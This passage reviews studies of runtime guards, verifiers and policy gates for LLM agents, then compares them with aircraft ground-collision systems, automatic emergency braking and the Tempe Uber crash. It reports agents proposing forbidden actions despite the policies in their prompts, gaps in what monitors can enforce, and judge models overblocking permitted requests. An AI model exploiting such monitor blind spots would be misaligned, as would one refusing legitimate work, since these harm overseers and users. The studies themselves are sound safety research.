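Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. That conclusion rests on one study, and they give it their lowest grade of certainty. They also found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

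*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a shop. The agents used two fairly small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and every agent had the company's policy in its prompt. In some versions, the same model also served as a verifier that could reject a proposed action and explain why. The verifier caught up to 94% of forbidden proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. After a rejection, they seldom found a permitted way to finish. The versions with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because they added a separate planning step.

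The verifier did not cause the low success rate, though. The larger model completed 22.7% of the airline tasks without it and 23.3% with a verifier that had the policy, and every completed task involved a violation. The 94% figure also needs caution, because the verifier probably missed many violations that an audit counted. The audit found that this model had acted on unsupported customer or order details in 93.7% of its shop episodes. The study is good evidence that a weak verifier cannot make up for a weak agent, but much weaker evidence that enforcement itself makes agents fail.

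Enforcement can even raise task success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found this in *Reason Less, Verify More* with the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They used gates, which are short programs that check a proposed change against the database before it takes effect. For example, one gate checks a booking's fare, timing, insurance and flight status before the agent can cancel it. The gates don't use a language model, so the same proposal in the same state always gets the same answer.

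Four gates raised the success rate of a GPT-4o-mini agent from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%. In a smaller test that was not repeated, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with gates.

Reddy and colleagues identify three conditions that made this possible: the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without reporting an error, the database contains the facts needed to check the rule, and the tasks tempt agents to break it. Without gates, 78% of the failures they observed left the database in the wrong state with no error message. In the shop, the tools already block most forbidden changes, and gates added little. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to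 chance. A mistake in one gate, which blocked valid second attempts, explains much of the drop.

Another likely reason blocking helped so much at the airline is that many of its tasks involve requests the agent should refuse. If a gate stops a forbidden cancellation, the booking stays as it should be, and the agent doesn't have to find another plan. When the correct outcome requires a different action, the agent still has to find it. In one task, the agent was repeatedly blocked by a gate, like the robot that keeps returning to a barred door, and it failed all five attempts.

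A gate's accuracy also matters. The cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked a change, accounts for almost all of the improvement. A baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used the same benchmark but had a language model verify each change. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of shop episodes. Adding the verifier, and letting agents correct rejected changes or end the episode safely, did not significantly reduce these rates. For GPT-4.1 in the shop, the gates turned 17 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, but this difference could be due to chance after accounting for the number of comparisons.

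Im traced two of the shop failures to the information the verifier received. To save space, the software gave the verifier a shortened record of the conversation, which left out the order's status in one case and the step where the customer proved their identity in the other. The verifier therefore rejected valid requests. The agent could not have avoided these overrides by planning, because it was already doing the right thing.

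An override can also steer the agent to a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which constrains a model as it writes a tool call so that the finished call complies with rules about the order of actions. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. A safety filter that adjusts a robot's command and keeps the robot moving uses the same idea.

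### Which rules a guard can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a guard can enforce if it has to decide before each irreversible action and must never interfere with an agent that is complying. Suppose the guard always gets correct answers to the factual questions it relies on. Then it can enforce a rule exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every violation happens at a definite point, so a finite record of the agent's actions is enough to prove it.
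- The guard has the right kind of memory to distinguish permitted records from forbidden ones.

The guard adds each proposed action to the record of earlier events and blocks the action if the result would be forbidden. To enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, for example, it keeps a running total for each one. If the limit is $500 and the agent has already sent a recipient $400 that day, the guard allows another $100 but blocks $200. To enforce a rule against sending anything after the user withdraws access, the guard only needs to record the withdrawal. Both rules depend on earlier events, but the violation occurs in a single action, so the guard can block it without looking ahead.

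No guard of this kind can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the guard cannot determine whether the confirmation will follow. It cannot reverse a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment interferes with agents that would have sent the confirmation.

Ray's theorem also assumes that blocking an action is always safe. This is reasonable for a bank transfer, but not for the stove, because the ten minutes keep running while the agent stands still. A guard for the stove has to act while the agent still has time to get back. So checking the next action can be enough to protect a database, but an agent in a kitchen or on a road needs a shield or a forecast.

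Rules that require judgement are harder to enforce. Software can add up transfers, but a rule against emailing private information needs a model to decide what is private, and the model will make mistakes. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 permitted and forbidden instructions. With every judge, Ray's method of setting the threshold had to block every instruction to keep missed violations below 5%. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, still blocked 78% of the permitted instructions. The small sample contributed to this overblocking, since only 35 instructions were forbidden and the method is cautious when it has few examples.

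Ray also proves that tests without a guard cannot show how well an agent will work with one. The proof uses two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After the guard first blocks them, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

This also applies to ProbGuard. Its chain comes from runs recorded before deployment and stays fixed afterwards, so its probabilities may be wrong once an alert has changed the agent's plan. The household results above don't have this problem, because Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured them with the alerts switched on.

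### Rules in the prompt and in training

A rule learned in training can affect an agent's plan from the first step. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to reason about written safety policies. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. Training on such texts changes which actions a model tends to choose, somewhat as a reward penalty does for a robot.

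Written principles are less exact than the constraints in a robot's objective. Dantas and colleagues point out that the principles in a constitution can conflict, and that a model cannot prove it has complied with any of them. General training also can't cover every rule an employer might set, such as a $500 limit on transfers. Designers usually put such rules in the prompt.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt makes violations less likely but enforces nothing, because it cannot block a forbidden action once the agent proposes it. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference enforcement makes. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests that would lead an agent to break a rule, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. The rules included spending limits, working hours and restrictions on access to other people's records. As a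 guard, they used a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which they had trained to judge proposed actions against a written policy.

| Set-up | Risky requests that led to a violation | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No policy in the prompt, no guard | 98.5% | 0% |
| Policy in the prompt, no guard | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| No policy in the prompt, trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The first figure is high mainly because the researchers built the test from cases in which an agent without the policy had made a forbidden call. Compared with that baseline, the prompt alone prevented most violations. The trained guard prevented more and blocked slightly fewer harmless requests.

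However, the guard had ten rounds of training on rules of the same kinds, while the agent had only read the rules in its prompt. Before this training, the guard let violations through in 19.6% of cases, which is worse than the prompted agent. Much of the difference may therefore come from the training rather than from having a separate guard. Shang and colleagues did not give the agent the same training, so their results can't show whether a trained-in rule would have worked as well.

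The test also can't show whether the prompted agent planned better. Every violation in it is visible in a single call, so the agent gains nothing by choosing a different route earlier. Shang and colleagues did not measure task completion or combine the prompt with the guard.

In the gate experiments, Reddy and colleagues left the policy in the agent's prompt throughout, so the agent had both the written policy and the gates. The gates still blocked at least one action in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o-mini and in 43 of 250 with GPT-5.2, the stronger model. Some of these blocks were mistaken, but many were correct, so both models proposed changes that their own instructions ruled out. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether more forceful wording in the prompt would have had the same effect as the gates.

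A prompt can also state a policy without describing the guard that enforces it. The agents in the gate experiments had the airline's rules, but the gates were the only difference between the two conditions, so the prompt did not mention that software would block a forbidden change. These agents resemble the driving planner that Hu and colleagues call "safety-aware but shielding-agnostic", because they had a reason to avoid violations but did not know when an override would come or how much it would hinder them.

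None of these experiments compares an agent with trained-in rules and an agent with a runtime guard on the same tasks, or measures whether an agent changes its early steps to avoid a restriction it will meet later. A suitable test would use tasks like the stove example, where the agent has to choose a safe plan before any rule applies. Researchers could leave the guard on and compare four versions of the agent: one with no information about the rule, one with the policy, one with the policy and a description of the guard, and one trained on the rule. An agent that anticipates the guard should trigger fewer overrides and complete at least as many tasks. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses every task would trigger no overrides.

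## Deployed systems: last-moment protection in aircraft and cars

Air forces and carmakers have used trigger-time constraints for years to prevent deadly crashes. The planner is usually a pilot or driver who already wants to avoid hitting the ground or the car in front. Most of the evidence from long use is therefore about late overrides that back up a planner who has largely internalized the constraint.

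### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and an instructor in another jet called over the radio three times. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

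Auto GCAS is a backup-based safety filter with a prepared recovery manoeuvre. It takes over when the predicted path of that manoeuvre gets too close to the ground. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a case in which the system rolled the aircraft upright and climbed at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

A simplified calculation shows how the trigger depends on the dive. Suppose an aircraft flies at speed v, dives at an angle θ, takes t seconds to roll level and then pulls up with a net acceleration a. Over flat ground and at constant speed, it loses a height of

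v t sin θ + (v² / a)(1 − cos θ).

At 250 metres per second, with one second to roll and a net acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses about 630 metres of altitude in a 45-degree dive, about 70 metres in a 10-degree dive, and none in level flight. The system can therefore let a pilot fly level at 100 metres but take over above 600 metres in a steep dive. A real system also needs terrain data and a margin for error.

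The US Air Force's Air Combat Command lists a requirement that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *F-16 collision avoidance system could save lives* describes the goal as more safety without interfering with the pilot or reducing the aircraft's performance. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so an earlier trigger would interrupt many manoeuvres they could have finished safely. Pilots would probably lose trust in a system that did this often.

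Warnings interfere less, but they need a pilot who can respond. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, most fighters' collision avoidance systems relied on the pilot to act, and any further large drop in accidents would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger itself.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground-collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. But the count of saves comes from a company that helped develop the system, and it doesn't give a success rate because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out unnecessary activations. The system protects only against hitting the ground,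 and its developers built a separate one for collisions in the air.

These saves provide little evidence about planners that fail to anticipate an override. Pilots are trained and motivated to avoid terrain, and Auto GCAS takes over when they are unconscious, disoriented or overloaded. An unconscious pilot can't plan, so the late override is the only protection left. A planner that regularly dived at the ground because it had no model of the override would be a very different test. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

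### Automatic emergency braking

Carmakers now fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

The large numbers allow a much better measurement than for fighter jets. For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a partnership of carmakers and the US government linked data on 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. The researchers didn't know how far each vehicle had travelled. They therefore compared how often vehicles hit the one in front with how often another vehicle hit them from behind, which AEB should not affect:

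effectiveness = 1 − (striking / struck, with AEB) / (striking / struck, without AEB).

For example, if vehicles without AEB strike 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and vehicles with AEB strike 51 times, the effectiveness is 49%. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the vehicle's model year. The table gives the estimated reductions:

| Crash | All crashes studied | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
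|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist | 8.5% | 7.9% | 10.0% |

The first row is strong evidence that a late override can prevent many crashes. The estimate rose from 45.5% for vehicles of model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. The estimate might be slightly too high if sudden automatic braking causes more cars to be hit from behind, because the method treats those crashes as unrelated to AEB. But some drivers may have switched AEB off, which would make it look less effective than it is when active.

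AEB was less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and on roads that weren't dry. PARTS suggests that its smaller effect on serious and fatal crashes may be due to high speeds and impaired drivers.

High speed is a basic problem for any brake that waits until the last moment. If a car begins to brake T seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, with a deceleration of a, it can stop in time only if

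v ≤ 2aT.

With one second of warning and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car can stop before hitting an obstacle only if it is travelling at 16 metres per second (about 36 mph) or less. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) would still hit the obstacle at about 20 metres per second. Braking earlier would help but, as with fighter jets, would cause more unnecessary overrides.

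Regulators face the same compromise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has adopted a stricter standard requiring AEB to activate at up to 90 mph, but in November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking.

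Results for pedestrians vary more. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights. PARTS's lower figure also covers cyclists and includes only crashes with a reported injury, which may explain part of the gap. Newer systems do better in the dark, and AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that night-time avoidance in tests by the motoring association AAA rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. High-visibility clothing sometimes helped, but sometimes made the system fail to detect the pedestrian.

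Unusual movements by other vehicles are another weakness. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes tests of four 2026 models at intersections. All four avoided collisions in the standard scenarios, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

All these studies measure what AEB adds to a driver or a test car. None compares it with an internalized constraint, such as a driver's habit of always leaving a long gap. A driver with that habit would rarely need AEB, but police reports don't record following distances, so PARTS can't show whether AEB prevents more crashes than a longer gap would.

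### The Tempe crash

In Tempe, Arizona, the planner was a computer and the last-moment protection was a person. On the evening of March 18, 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo SUV, with an operator in the driver's seat. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

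| Seconds before impact | Speed | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, but the system classifies her as a vehicle that is not on the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object, either standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle, first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
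| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It predicts a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer around it and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman early but never predicted that she would cross. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed how she was moving. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

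Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the system checked the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over, but it didn't alert the operator until the delay ended. The system was designed to brake hard after the delay only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits on deceleration and on how quickly braking could build up. By then it couldn't, so it planned only a gentle slowdown.

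A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the system had braked without the delay, within its braking limits, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. Better prediction would have made a much larger difference. In Uber's simulation of the crash with later software, the system correctly predicted the woman's path, began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her.

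A stronger late override might also have worked. The Volvo had its own AEB, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. AEB activated 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented a collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get past. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed down significantly.

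Uber's design instead relied on the operator to intervene, but the driving system could not check whether the operator was watching the road. The operator was streaming a video and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. Uber's design resembles the doorway planner that assumes its safety rule always works, except that the driving system also failed to predict the danger.

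After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept the Volvo's AEB active and put a second operator in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so the result doesn't show whether the car could brake as readily at the speed of the original crash without more false alarms.

### People who rely on being protected

People can also make the opposite mistake of relying too much on a safeguard, as some shielded agents learn to depend on their shield. A driver who expects the car to brake may follow more closely or look at a phone, which could cancel some of the benefit.

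The NTSB's investigation gives clear examples of people paying less attention. While the car was moving, the Tempe operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she kept her phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the videos. There is no comparable record of how often these operators used their phones when driving manually, so the figures don't measure how much the automation changed their behaviour.

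The NTSB attributes the Tempe operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than one should. It cites earlier research that found this in simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, and concludes that people are consistently poor at watching for rare failures. They get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so a more reliable system may get less attention. The NTSB also found overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

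Crash investigations start with cases in which protection failed, so they can't show how often protected drivers take more risk. The PARTS data are more useful for this, at least for AEB. If drivers with AEB followed more closely and caused extra crashes as a result, those crashes are already counted in the data. Rear-end striking crashes still fell by about half, so any such change did not cancel the benefit. However, drivers may have changed their behaviour in smaller ways, and the estimate doesn't include other kinds of crash that riskier driving might cause.

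PARTS also found that vehicles that gave drivers only a warning when they left their lane had 2% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, a difference that could be due to chance. Drivers may have ignored the warnings, turned them off, or relied on them and paid less attention. The data can't distinguish these explanations, because they include neither the drivers' attention nor whether the system was on.

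The type of protection probably affects how much people rely on it. AEB acts only in an emergency, so relying on it saves the driver little effort. The Tempe system did all the driving and left the operator only to watch for mistakes, which made it much easier to stop paying attention.
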